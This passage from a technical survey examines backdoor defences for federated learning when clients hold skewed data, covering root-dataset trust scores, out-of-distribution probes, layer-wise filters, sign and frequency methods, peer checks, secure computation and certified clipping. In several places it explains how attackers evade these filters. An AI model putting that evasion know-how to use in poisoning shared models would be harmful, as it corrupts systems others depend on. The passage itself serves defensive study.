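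These defences may fail because cosine similarity measures the direction of the whole update, and the backdoor may be a small part of it. Suppose a malicious update has an honest part, in the same direction as the server's update, and a backdoor part at right angles to it and half as long. Its trust score is still $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. An honest client with an unusual mix of classes could easily score lower.

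When clients' data are skewed, FLTrust can also reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. *FLAIN* (2024) tested FLTrust against split-trigger attacks at alpha = 0.5. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, FLTrust gave some protection, but the model lost much of its clean-input accuracy.

In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) tried to fix the mismatch between the root data and the clients' data by grouping clients with similar data and giving each group its own root dataset. FLTrust ran within each group, and the server then combined the groups' results. One of their tests, a rare example of natural domain skew, used wildlife-camera photos from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients for each.

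Under an attack meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while the grouped version's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Separate references helped, but plain FedAvg was more accurate than both, with or without an attack. Rassou and Gonzalez trained for only 200 rounds and did not test a backdoor on these photos.

Separate root datasets also multiply the clean data the server needs. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 MNIST examples among ten groups, accuracy without an attack was 78.8%, compared with 96.3% when each group had 100 examples. The server also needs each client's group assignment, which was available in the MNIST test because the researchers grouped clients by their most common digit.

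### Validation, fine-tuning and pruning

A server can run each client's model on clean examples and reject the models that perform badly, instead of comparing updates. Cao and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind, developed by some of the same researchers, was ineffective in many cases. Backdoors are especially hard to catch this way because a backdoored model can be as accurate on clean validation data as an honest client's model.

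Tusar and Sazid measured how much knowing the trigger helps a defence. Their defence, RepGuard, scores each client's model on the root data by its accuracy and by how closely its internal features and outputs match those of a server-trained model. In one set of tests, the ASR against RepGuard was 49%. It fell to 12% when the server could also add the attacker's exact trigger to its examples, which no real server could expect to do. They argue that the very low ASRs reported for similar defences depend on this kind of knowledge.

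Validation can also penalise honest clients with few classes. If a client holds two of ten classes and its model learns to predict only those two, it will get about 20% on a balanced validation set. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) scores each client relative to the others in the same round, so a client can pass without improving the validation result. This reduces the problem, but the method still accepted a smaller share of honest clients at alpha = 0.1 than at 0.5. The results don't show whether the rejected clients were the ones with the most unusual data.

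A server can use its clean data to repair the global model instead of judging clients. *Hammer and Anvil* uses fine-tuning, which continues training the model on clean examples in the hope that the backdoor fades. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean examples, since a backdoor may rely on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely use. In the *FLAIN* tests, pruning performed poorly on CIFAR-10.

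Pruning and fine-tuning can undo what honest clients contributed, even though neither method rejects those clients. If the clean dataset has no examples of a rare class, the neurons that recognise that class may look inactive, and pruning may remove them. Fine-tuning on the same dataset does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognise the class.

### Why suitable data are hard to get

Because clients' data are private, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, assume that the server has no clean data from the clients' distribution and regard pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as infeasible. Cao and colleagues argue that the server needs only a small clean dataset, which it can collect without accessing the clients' data. They cite Google, which had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset, and suggest paying people to label digits.

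Whether a clean server dataset is hard to collect depends on the task. Almost anyone can label a digit, but labelling a medical scan takes a specialist, and the scans are private. When honest clients legitimately disagree about labels, as in judging the sentiment of a message, the server's labels also favour some of those clients over others.

Sometimes the server already has the data. Perifanis and Pavlidis point out that companies often train a model centrally before adapting it through federated learning, so they can keep some of the original examples as a root dataset at almost no cost. But companies usually add the federated stage to learn from data unlike their own. Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that the trust scores would be less reliable if the root dataset differed from the clients' data. In their own tests, the root dataset came from the same distribution as the evaluation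 images, which favoured FLTrust.

Clean data could also come from public datasets or volunteers. An attacker may have tampered with public data, which may also differ from the clients' data. Cao and colleagues warn that FLTrust may not withstand a root dataset poisoned by an insider or by data from the internet. Using data from people who agree to share it avoids the privacy problem, but those people may not be typical. Employees, for example, may not write like a keyboard app's users around the world.

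Small datasets are practical to collect, but they are likely to miss rare cases. If a class makes up 1% of all data, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. For a class that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 90%. Even larger samples can contain few rare examples when classes are very uneven. In one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, 96% of the records are harmless, so a random sample of 1,024 would contain only about 41 attacks, spread over nine types. The server could deliberately collect more rare examples, but it would first need to know which rare cases its clients have.

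A server with enough clean data could train the model by itself. *Hammer and Anvil* therefore limits the server's share to 1% to 4% of all training data and keeps it smaller than an average client's dataset. Zawad and colleagues' server-side retraining, described earlier, used a larger dataset, a tenth the size of the whole training set.

FLTrust's root dataset is much too small to replace federated learning. On non-IID MNIST data, a model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Clients with data the server lacks contribute most to that improvement, but a comparison with the server's data is also most likely to misjudge them.

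Some newer defences generate the server's images instead of collecting them. The server can also use data unrelated to the task.

### Using data from outside the task

Li and Dai (2024) assume in *BackdoorIndicator* that the server has no data from the clients' distribution. The server instead uses out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the task's classes, such as handwritten characters when the task is to classify photos of animals and vehicles.

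Li and Dai's method relies on an interaction between backdoors. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to misclassify cars in front of striped walls, then stopped that training and planted a second backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern. When both backdoors had the same target label, the second helped preserve the first, which otherwise faded quickly. They reason that any triggered image is unusual compared with the target class's ordinary images, so training on one unusual pattern helps the model remember others with the same label.

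BackdoorIndicator uses this effect to test clients:

1. The server gives each out-of-distribution image a random label from the task's classes.
2. At the start of a round, it briefly trains the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, and sends the result to the clients.
3. The clients train on their own data. Honest training tends to erase the random labels, but training a backdoor tends to preserve those that match its target label.
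4. For each label, the server measures how often a returned model still gives that label to the images it was assigned to. If the highest of these rates is above a threshold, the server rejects the client and treats that label as the suspected target.
5. The server averages the remaining updates.

Many image networks also store running averages of their internal signals, which they use to normalise new inputs. The server records these averages during step 2 and restores them before measuring in step 4, because the shift in the averages would otherwise hide the effect.

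The test doesn't compare clients with one another, and the server doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label. But the server must change the model it sends out and inspect every model clients return, so standard secure aggregation would block the test.

Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.2, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. In a pixel-trigger attack that began at round 1,200, it caught 99.2% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 15.0% of honest ones. The backdoor worked on 15.5% of triggered images at the end of the attack. FLAME caught 1.6% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 44.0% of honest ones, and the backdoor worked on 88.1% of triggered images.

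Other attacks were harder to detect. Using BackdoorIndicator, the server caught only 16.8% of the updates from Chameleon, an attack that trains a backdoor to last longer, when Chameleon used a natural feature as its trigger and began at round 400.

Li and colleagues, who developed Coward as a rival method, found more false positives. At alpha = 0.3, BackdoorIndicator wrongly rejected 31.0% of honest updates on CIFAR-10, 43.6% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photos) and 45.6% on EMNIST. The ASR was still 24.2% on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% on CIFAR-100. They say the false positives occur because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. An honest client's model can therefore give nearly all the out-of-distribution images the same label, and so appear to have retained the server's labels for that class.

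Label skew does not explain all of these errors. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, the false-positive rate was even higher at alpha = 0.9, at 47.0% and 57.8%. The error rate also depends on which images the server uses. Li and Dai suggest that even random noise would work, which would spare the server from collecting images. But Li and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator wrongly rejected 57.4% of honest updates when the server used noise, compared with 14.2% when it used CIFAR-100 photos and 24.0% when it used handwritten characters.

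## How can a server filter varied clients without clean data?

Without clean data, a server can judge clients only by what they send. As in the earlier example of the ten reports, no filter can then be right in every case, so each method below assumes that a backdoor differs from unusual data in some particular way. Some methods look for the backdoor in a few layers of the network. Others examine the signs of the parameter changes, which parameters matter most, or a client's behaviour over several rounds. Most still require a majority of honest clients.

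### Comparing clients on a few layers

Backdoor attacks often concentrate their changes in a small part of the network, and millions of ordinary changes can hide them when a server compares whole updates. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, therefore compare clients only on the layers where they disagree most. For each layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between every two clients' changes,

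$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{\Delta_i^\ell\cdot\Delta_j^\ell}{\|\Delta_i^\ell\|\,\|\Delta_j^\ell\|}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $\Delta_i^\ell$ is client $i$'s change to that layer. In the experiments, the server took the five highest-scoring layers in each round.

A high score doesn't prove that a layer contains a backdoor. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious. On one layer, honest clients are 0.2 apart, malicious clients are 0.1 apart, and an honest and a malicious client are 0.8 apart. The layer's score is 0.40. A layer on which every pair of clients is 0.4 apart gets the same score without an attack. Label skew can easily produce that much disagreement, especially in the output layer.

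To tell these cases apart, the server applies FLAME's clustering step to the selected layers only. It provisionally trusts the majority cluster and treats all other clients as suspects. With 20 clients, the majority cluster must contain at least 11.

Abacha and colleagues expect this clustering to make mistakes in both directions, so the server then gives every client an alignment score,

$$s_j = \frac{(w_j-\bar w)\cdot\bar\Delta}{\|w_j-\bar w\|\,\|\bar\Delta\|},$$

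where $w_j$ is the client's model, $\bar w$ is the average model and $\bar\Delta$ is the average update. This step uses a fixed set of middle and late layers, so that scores from different rounds are comparable. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages each client's scores over all rounds so far. It then makes two corrections:

1. It moves a trusted client to the suspects if the client's score is unusually high, meaning more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the trusted group's upper quartile.
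2. It rescues suspects whose score is at or below a cutoff. The cutoff is 0.4 or the suspects' median score, whichever is lower.

The server repairs the remaining suspects' models instead of discarding them. For each suspect, it finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's versions of the five selected layers into the suspect's model. In the final average, trusted clients have a weight of 1, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired models 0.3. With 11 trusted, five rescued and four repaired clients, each repaired model makes up 1.9% of the average, compared with 5% under equal weights.

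An honest client that the filter wrongly flags loses its changes to the selected layers, where it may differ most from other clients, but still contributes its changes to the other layers. A malicious client's changes to those other layers also stay in the average, so the method works only if the backdoor is concentrated in the selected layers.

### What the alignment score measures

*FedSurrogate* describes its score as high for honest clients and low for attackers, but both of its corrections treat a high score as suspicious. Its explanation of the cutoff also implies that attackers score high, because it predicts a high median when most suspects are attackers.

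Some algebra suggests why the rules may still work. Every client starts from the same global model, so $w_j-\bar w$ equals $\Delta_j-\bar\Delta$. The score therefore shows whether a client moved further in the average direction than clients did on average, rather than comparing the client's update with the average update.

Suppose the average update is (1, 0). An honest client with unusual data sends (0.5, 0.8), which differs from the average by (−0.5, 0.8) and scores −0.53 before rescaling. A malicious client sends a longer update, (2.5, 0.8), which scores 0.88. The rules would rescue the honest client and exclude the malicious one. But a malicious client that sent (0.5, −0.8) would also score −0.53, so the rules could rescue it too.

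In the experiments, malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round and honest clients made two, which may have made the malicious updates longer. The score may have detected this extra training rather than the backdoor. When Abacha and colleagues tested attackers that imitated the direction of honest updates, the attack success rate stayed below 2.6%, but imitating the direction does not make an update shorter.

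A test of the cutoff supports the rules as written. When the researchers raised the cutoff's upper limit from 0.1 to 0.4, the server rescued more low-scoring suspects, and the false-positive rate fell from 24.7% to 3.7%. The server still caught 99.8% of malicious clients, so almost all the suspects it rescued must have been honest.

The cutoff also never exceeds the suspects' median score, so the server can rescue at most about half of them. Even in a round without attackers, when all suspects are honest, about half or more remain flagged.

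### How well FedSurrogate worked

Abacha and colleagues trained 20 clients for 100 rounds on four image datasets at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5. Four malicious clients each poisoned 30% of their data. The researchers tested a whole patch trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin. Their comparison included AlignIns, a filter introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025). The table shows main-task accuracy (MA) and ASR, averaged over the three attacks, and the range of false-positive rates (FPR).

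| Defence | CIFAR-10: MA / ASR | CIFAR-10: FPR | CIFAR-100: MA / ASR | CIFAR-100: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% / 81.9% | – | 69.8% / 76.6% | – |
| FoolsGold | 86.3% / 25.9% | 33–42% | 66.4% / 3.6% | 1–22% |
| FLAME | 83.3% / 1.8% | 32% | 56.8% / 0.3% | 32% |
| AlignIns | 87.6% / 60.7% | 40–42% | 65.4% / 0.2% | 6–29% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% / 1.8% | 5–9% | 66.7% / 0.2% | 2–8% |

Across all four datasets, FedSurrogate's ASR stayed below 2.1% and its false-positive rate below 10%. FLAME, the closest comparably effective defence, wrongly rejected 31% to 32% of honest clients. The paper's claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-positive rate in every test is overstated. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold wrongly penalised 1.0% of honest clients and kept the ASR at 0.2%, while FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 7.9%.

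FLAME's false-positive rate may reflect the experiment's setup more than skewed data. With 16 honest clients and a minimum cluster size of 11, a cluster of exactly 11 honest clients leaves out the other five, or 31.25%. FLAME's rate was close to this on every dataset, so it probably chose the smallest permitted cluster almost every time. FedSurrogate's clustering uses the same minimum, which suggests that its advantage comes mainly from rescuing suspects afterwards. That step also raised main-task accuracy by 1.56 percentage points, more than any other part of the method.

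FedSurrogate fails before malicious clients reach a majority. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. A layer-targeted attack raised the false-positive rate to 16.4%, although the ASR was only 1.1%. All the non-IID tests used an alpha of 0.5, so they don't measure the method's performance under severe skew.

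### Directions and signs

AlignIns checks the direction of each update at several levels of detail, including the signs of its entries. Signs can reveal a difference that cosine similarity misses. The updates (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the first entry dominates, but only one of their four signs matches. An attacker who spreads a backdoor over many small changes could produce this pattern.

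Honest clients with different data can also disagree about many signs. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AlignIns kept the average ASR at 0.3% on IID data, but at alpha = 0.5 it caught only about a third of the malicious updates and the ASR rose to 60.7%. It did much better on CIFAR-100 at the same alpha. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates vary more in direction with 100 classes, so a tight group of malicious updates is easier to isolate. If so, AlignIns can benefit from skew as long as the attackers resemble one another.

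*Fedward* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) relies on signs more directly. Before comparing clients, it replaces each entry in a layer's update with the entry's sign multiplied by the layer's largest absolute value. The update (0.5, −0.01, 0.02) becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so a tiny malicious change counts as much as a large one. The server then looks for a dense cluster containing more than half of the clients and limits the size of the updates it accepts.

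In one test with split triggers, 14.2% of malicious models escaped the filter on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. Under FLAME, the share reached 34.5% and 23.9% in other settings on the same datasets. The method's weakness is that it also magnifies noise in honest clients' updates. If an honest client's change to a parameter is close to zero, its sign may be due to chance, but it gets the same weight as a large, consistent change.

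Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, do the opposite and emphasise large entries. They raise the size of each entry of a normalised update to a power $\varphi$ and keep its sign. With $\varphi = 2$, the entries 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger one is nine times as big as the smaller one instead of three times. An earlier defence, Scope, uses a fixed power. FAROS sets a new one in each round:

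$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD_t},$$

where $D_t$ is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, and $\varphi_{\max}$ and $k$ are constants. When the distances vary little, Hu and colleagues suspect a well-hidden attack, and the power is high. When they vary a lot, the cause may be an obvious attack or varied data, and the power falls towards 1 to protect honest clients. A careful attacker can take advantage of this, because strong skew among honest clients turns down the amplification that would have exposed the backdoor.

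FAROS also replaces the single client update that Scope uses as a reference with an average of several. It finds the group of clients whose updates have the smallest total distance to all the others, averages those updates and accepts a fixed number of clients closest to that average. One badly chosen client is therefore less harmful, but the filter still favours honest clients with typical data.

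The tests used 200 clients, with 20 in each round, at an alpha of 0.4. In the main results table, an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 2.7% under FAROS and 5.1% under Scope, but the text gives 4.7% for FAROS. Other numbers in the paper also conflict, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a test of the components, adaptive scaling alone did worse than Scope (an ASR of 8.2% against 6.0%), and only the combination of adaptive scaling and the reference group did better than Scope.

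### Which parameters matter to a client

Fisher information measures how important a parameter $v$ is for a set of data $D$:

$$F_v(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,w)}{\partial w_v}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative shows how much the probability of the correct label $y$ changes when the parameter changes slightly. Squaring it stops positive and negative values from cancelling out across examples. A parameter with derivatives of 2 and −2 on two examples has an importance of 4, and one with derivatives of 0.1 and −0.1 has an importance of 0.01.

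Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use this measure in a method called SDFC. They expect a client with poisoned or very unusual data to depend on different parameters from those that matter for the overall task. SDFC compares each parameter's importance on the client's data with its importance on clean validation data,

$$H_{k,v} = \left|F_v(D_k)-F_v(U)\right|,$$

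where $D_k$ is client $k$'s dataset and $U$ is the validation set. During local training, a penalty discourages changes to parameters with a large $H_{k,v}$. During aggregation, the server gives less weight to clients whose values of $H_{k,v}$ add up to a large total.

SDFC needs clean data, but it does not need honest clients to be alike or in the majority. The server held 256 clean examples in the main tests, although 16 worked about as well on CIFAR-10. SDFC also needs malicious clients to cooperate, because clients apply the penalty during their own training.

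The second requirement matters more because SDFC's training penalty blocks the backdoor more often than its new aggregation weights do. With three of ten clients malicious and an alpha of 0.5, the backdoor failed on 33.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images without either component, 48.6% with the aggregation weights alone, 70.1% with the penalty alone, and 87.9% with both. On MNIST, it failed on 1.6% of triggered images with the aggregation weights alone and 88.0% with the penalty alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SDFC can't stop clients that refuse to apply the penalty. The usual threat model assumes that attackers control their own training, so a server can count only on the much weaker aggregation step.

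The same research group tried to remove the need for validation data in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024). Its method, Fisher Discrepancy Cluster and Rescale, is based on the observation that poisoned data and honest but unusual data make different parameters important. It reweights parameter updates by their importance to each client's local data and gives important parameters more influence on the global model.

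This approach works only if backdoors produce a pattern of importance values that unusual honest data do not. The server also needs reliable values, which it can't calculate directly without the client's data. It must either estimate them from the update or trust the client's calculation, and a malicious client could calculate them on its clean examples alone.

### Inferring the class mix and looking for frequencies

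*BoBa* (2024) estimates clients' class mixes, as mentioned earlier, and groups clients into overlapping clusters that other detection methods can then use. Overlap is useful because clients rarely fall into separate groups. For example, the server could compare a client that has photos of animals and vehicles with both animal specialists and vehicle specialists.

Honest clients are more alike in smaller groups, but attackers can take over those groups more easily. If each client has a 20% chance of being malicious, attackers hold a majority in about 6% of random groups of five, while a majority in a group of 20 is extremely unlikely. Attackers can improve their odds by choosing similar class mixes to end up in the same group. Overlapping groups may help, since the server then compares each client with more than one set of neighbours. But the server has to infer each client's class mix from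 its update, and attackers control their own updates. Domain skew also remains a problem.

*FreqFed* (2023) treats the weights in an update as a signal and breaks it down into frequencies. A list of equal numbers contains only the lowest frequency, while 1, −1, 1, −1 consists mostly of high frequencies. The server looks for frequency patterns that indicate poisoning. The method needs no images, so it also works for text, graphs and network traffic.

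The frequencies depend on the order in which the network stores its weights, which is largely arbitrary. The server can still compare clients because they all start from the same global model and so use the same order. The comparison still assumes that poisoning changes the frequencies in a way that rare honest data do not, and only experiments can test that.

### Watching clients over several rounds

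Unusual behaviour in one round may be chance, but a malicious client usually pursues the same goal every time. FedSurrogate uses this idea when it averages alignment scores over rounds. Yuan and colleagues use it in FLAC, which measures the distance between clients $i$ and $j$ as

$$H_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(1-\cos(w'_i,w'_j)) + (1-\varepsilon)\,(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)).$$

Here $w'_i$ contains the client's current weights, with extra emphasis on the output layer, and $v_i$ is the change in its model over the last three rounds. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the balance between the two.

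FLAC then clusters the clients in two ways. One method links all clients in a tree of short connections, cuts the longest connection and flags the tighter of the two groups, since Yuan and colleagues assume that attackers are more alike than honest clients. The other, DBSCAN, finds dense groups. Each method caught some attacks that the other missed. On one time-series dataset, the tree found 170 malicious submissions, DBSCAN found 165, and together they found 213.

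Yuan and colleagues varied the skew with Dirichlet splits, but they report accuracy and not attack success rate. The attacks also look unlike ordinary backdoors. On CIFAR-10, they cut accuracy from 89.2% to about 44% without a defence, whereas a typical backdoor leaves it almost unchanged. FLAC restored accuracy to between 85.4% and 88.4%, which shows that it protects against sabotage but not that it stops a trigger from working.

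Methods based on past behaviour also need the same clients to return often. Every FedSurrogate client took part in every round. If the server picks 20 of 200 clients at random, a client in the current round has a 10% chance of having taken part three rounds ago. With ten million phones and 1,000 places per round, the chance is one in 10,000. These methods therefore suit a group of hospitals far better than a keyboard app.

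A good record can also protect a client that turns malicious later. Suppose a client has an average FedSurrogate score of 0.2 after 50 rounds and then scores 1.0 in every round. Its average takes 17 rounds to pass 0.4, and until then the rescue rule could keep readmitting it.

### Letting clients check one another

The server may have no clean data, but honest clients do. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, use that data to detect backdoors in decentralised learning, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours and there is no server. Their method, ARGUS, has each client examine the models it receives:

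1. For every possible target label, the client searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to the client's own images.
2. If the best pattern works often enough, the client asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found one too.
3. It rejects the model if enough neighbours found a similar pattern.
4. It stops accepting models from senders that it has to reject repeatedly.

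The comparison between neighbours is meant to distinguish backdoors from unusual data. A model trained mostly on cats may tend to predict "cat", so a client can easily find a pattern that causes that prediction. Another client with different images will probably find a different pattern. If the model contains a real backdoor, both clients should find something like the attacker's trigger.

Biswas and colleagues report that ARGUS reduced the ASR from more than 70% to below 7% on three image datasets. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that achieved by a defence given the attackers' identities. ARGUS's advantage over other defences grew as clients' data became more varied, whereas most filters' advantage shrinks.

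ARGUS needs each client to have enough honest neighbours to confirm a finding, though it does not need an honest majority across the whole network. It also assumes that all attackers use the same trigger and target label, and it is designed mainly for small patches. A server-based version would have to send clients one another's models, which would expose those models to many more parties.

### Filters under domain skew

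*DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences on images from different sources. Its Digits dataset combines MNIST with scanned postal digits, computer-generated digits and the photographed house numbers in SVHN. The tests used 20 clients and an alpha of 0.5, and 40% of the clients in each domain were malicious. The table gives average results for a patch trigger and accuracy on two of the four domains.

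| Defence | Average MA | Average ASR | MA on MNIST | MA on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.0% | 99.4% | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| FLAME | 76.2% | 95.9% | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| AlignIns | 58.0% | 62.3% | 90.5% | 34.8% |
| FLTrust | 11.9% | 100% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| DoBlock | 90.2% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 92.6% |

AlignIns failed to block most of the attack, and its accuracy was lower than FedAvg's by 7 percentage points on MNIST and 54 on SVHN. FLTrust did no better than guessing, even though it uses clean server data. The tests combined domain skew with label skew and an unusually large share of attackers, so they don't isolate the damage from domain skew.

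DoBlock avoids filtering altogether. Each client keeps its own classifier and never sends it to the server. The clients share only a "domain infuser", a small module that changes the style of an image, such as its brightness, contrast or texture. After extracting features $h(x)$ from an image $x$, the infuser scales and shifts them,

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\odot h(x)+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the domain it recognises, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. In each round, the client does the following:

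1. It keeps its classifier fixed and trains the infuser to recognise the client's domain and to produce images that the classifier still labels correctly.
2. It keeps the infuser fixed and trains the classifier on its original images, adding restyled images about half the time.
3. It sends the infuser to the server, which averages the infusers from all clients.

In DoBlock, a malicious client learns the link between trigger and label in its own classifier, which no other client receives. Tan and colleagues found that the attack depends on both adding triggers and changing labels. On Digits under FedAvg, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.4% with triggers alone, 10.2% with changed labels alone, and 99.4% with both.

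DoBlock's low ASR therefore follows largely from its design, and comparing it with a filter is not quite fair. There is no longer one global model, so each client has to learn the labels from its own examples. A client with only two of ten classes can't learn the other eight from anyone else, and a new client without labelled data has no classifier. The method also assumes that the infuser is too limited to carry a backdoor. Average ASR was at most 2.5% against eight known attacks, but those attacks come from systems in which clients share the classifier. An attacker could instead try to make the shared infuser distort other clients' images.

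### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

Every server-side filter described here needs access to individual updates, so none works with standard secure aggregation. Methods that track behaviour also require the server to recognise clients from one round to the next. Fisher-based methods also need statistics about clients' private data, which may reveal more than the updates do.

A server could use secure aggregation within small groups and filter the group totals, but it would have to accept or reject each group as a whole. If 20% of clients are malicious, only about a third of random groups of five contain no attacker.

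Nguyen and colleagues use secure two-party computation for FLAME. Two servers run the filter together, and neither can read an update unless they pool what they know. Each client splits every number in its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. It might split 5 into 12 and −7. Sums are easy because each server can add up the shares it holds, and combining the two results gives the correct total.

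Cosine distances also require products, which neither server can calculate from its own shares. A standard solution uses random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, prepared in advance and split between the servers in the same way. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the servers reveal only $d = x-a$ and $e = y-b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are random. The product is then

$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

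Suppose $x = 5$, $y = 8$, $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 6$. The servers reveal $d = 3$ and $e = 5$, and the formula gives 6 + 9 + 10 + 15 = 40. Each server calculates its share of this result from its shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so neither learns $x$, $y$ or their product. The servers can combine these multiplications with secure comparisons to calculate distances, cluster the clients and clip the accepted updates, and reveal only the combined model.

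Comparing clients' updates privately takes far more work than adding up masked updates. With 20 clients, there are 190 pairs to compare. For a ResNet-18 network with about 11 million parameters, that takes roughly two billion multiplications per round before clustering starts. Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN in the private version of FLAME because one step of HDBSCAN is very resource-intensive to run privately.

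More elaborate filters would be harder to convert to work on encrypted updates. FedSurrogate needs distances for every layer before it can choose five layers, and FAROS raises every entry to a power that changes from round to round. Hu and colleagues leave combining FAROS with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, to future work. Encryption also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If a private filter keeps rejecting the same hospital, the operators can't look at the hospital's updates to find out whether it is malicious or has unusual patients.

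## How can a backdoor be weakened or removed without clean server data?

Filtering requires deciding which clients to trust, which is harder when honest clients have unusual data. Some defences avoid this problem by treating every client alike, and are designed to make the backdoor itself ineffective. The server can change the global model, for example by limiting its weights or deleting neurons. Honest clients can also train in a way that counteracts the backdoor.

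Methods that weaken or remove a backdoor depend less on clients having similar data, because honest updates don't have to form a group. For example, the only client with night-time photos may send an update that lies far from the others, but that doesn't matter if the server accepts every update and honest clients train the model to ignore small patches. A repair can still damage parts of the model that only a few clients need. Each method also needs a substitute for clean server data, such as the clients' own examples, unlabelled images or an assumption about the attack.

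### Clipping and noise

FLAME clips updates to their median length, but Sun and colleagues used a fixed limit in their 2019 tests on digits handwritten by different people. With 30 equally weighted clients and a length limit of 3, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.1, however much it scales up its update.

The attacker in these tests knew the limit on update length, trained its update to fit within it and took part in every round. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the lower limit rarely affected them. Adding a little random noise to every parameter also weakened the backdoor when the limit was 5.

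Clipping needs no data, but the server has to choose the limit and the amount of noise, and Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing either. Clients with unusual data may send larger updates, in which case a low limit mostly shrinks theirs. Clipping also restricts the change in each round rather than the total. An attacker that moves the model by 0.1 per round could move it by 5 over 50 rounds if honest training undid none of the change.

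### What CRFL certifies

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed a version of clipping and noise with a mathematical guarantee. The server clips the combined model $w_t$ instead of the individual updates, then adds noise before sending it out:

$$\tilde{w}_t = \frac{w_t}{\max(1,\ \|w_t\|/\rho_t)} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the largest permitted length of the parameter vector and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the clipped model, which vote on the label of each input. If a backdoor has changed the model only slightly, most copies still vote as they would have done without it.

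The guarantee applies to one test input at a time. The winning label is the same as it would have been with clean training data, provided that the attackers' changes to each poisoned example are smaller than a certified radius:

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\sigma^2}{2RL^2C\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\sigma$ is the noise level in the round of the attack. There are $R$ attackers, and $a_i$ combines attacker $i$'s weight in the average, scaling factor, amount of local training and share of poisoned examples. $L$ bounds how much the loss gradient can change when the data changes. $C$ is at most 1 and reflects how much clipping, noise and honest training in later rounds weaken the attack.

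The radius is much larger when the vote has a clear winner. With vote shares of 70% and 10%, it is about 7.5 times as large as with 50% and 40%. Doubling the attackers' scaling factor halves the radius, and so does having two equally strong attackers instead of one.

To calculate the radius, the server must assume values for the number of attackers and the strength of their updates, which it doesn't know in practice. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex and that the attackers all act in the same round, then train honestly. The guarantee covers only whether the prediction changes, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

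Xie and colleagues tested CRFL with logistic regression, a single-layer model. The MNIST and EMNIST clients held IID data, while the clients with loan records held non-IID data, split by US state. More noise produced larger certified radii but lower accuracy. The attackers changed both inputs and labels, but the value of $L$ in these tests accounted only for changes to the inputs, so the certified radii don't cover the whole attack.

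Defending against stronger attacks can reduce accuracy much more. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, an attack that flips the signs of selected parameters. With enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds, the model lost nearly half its main-task accuracy compared with FedAvg.

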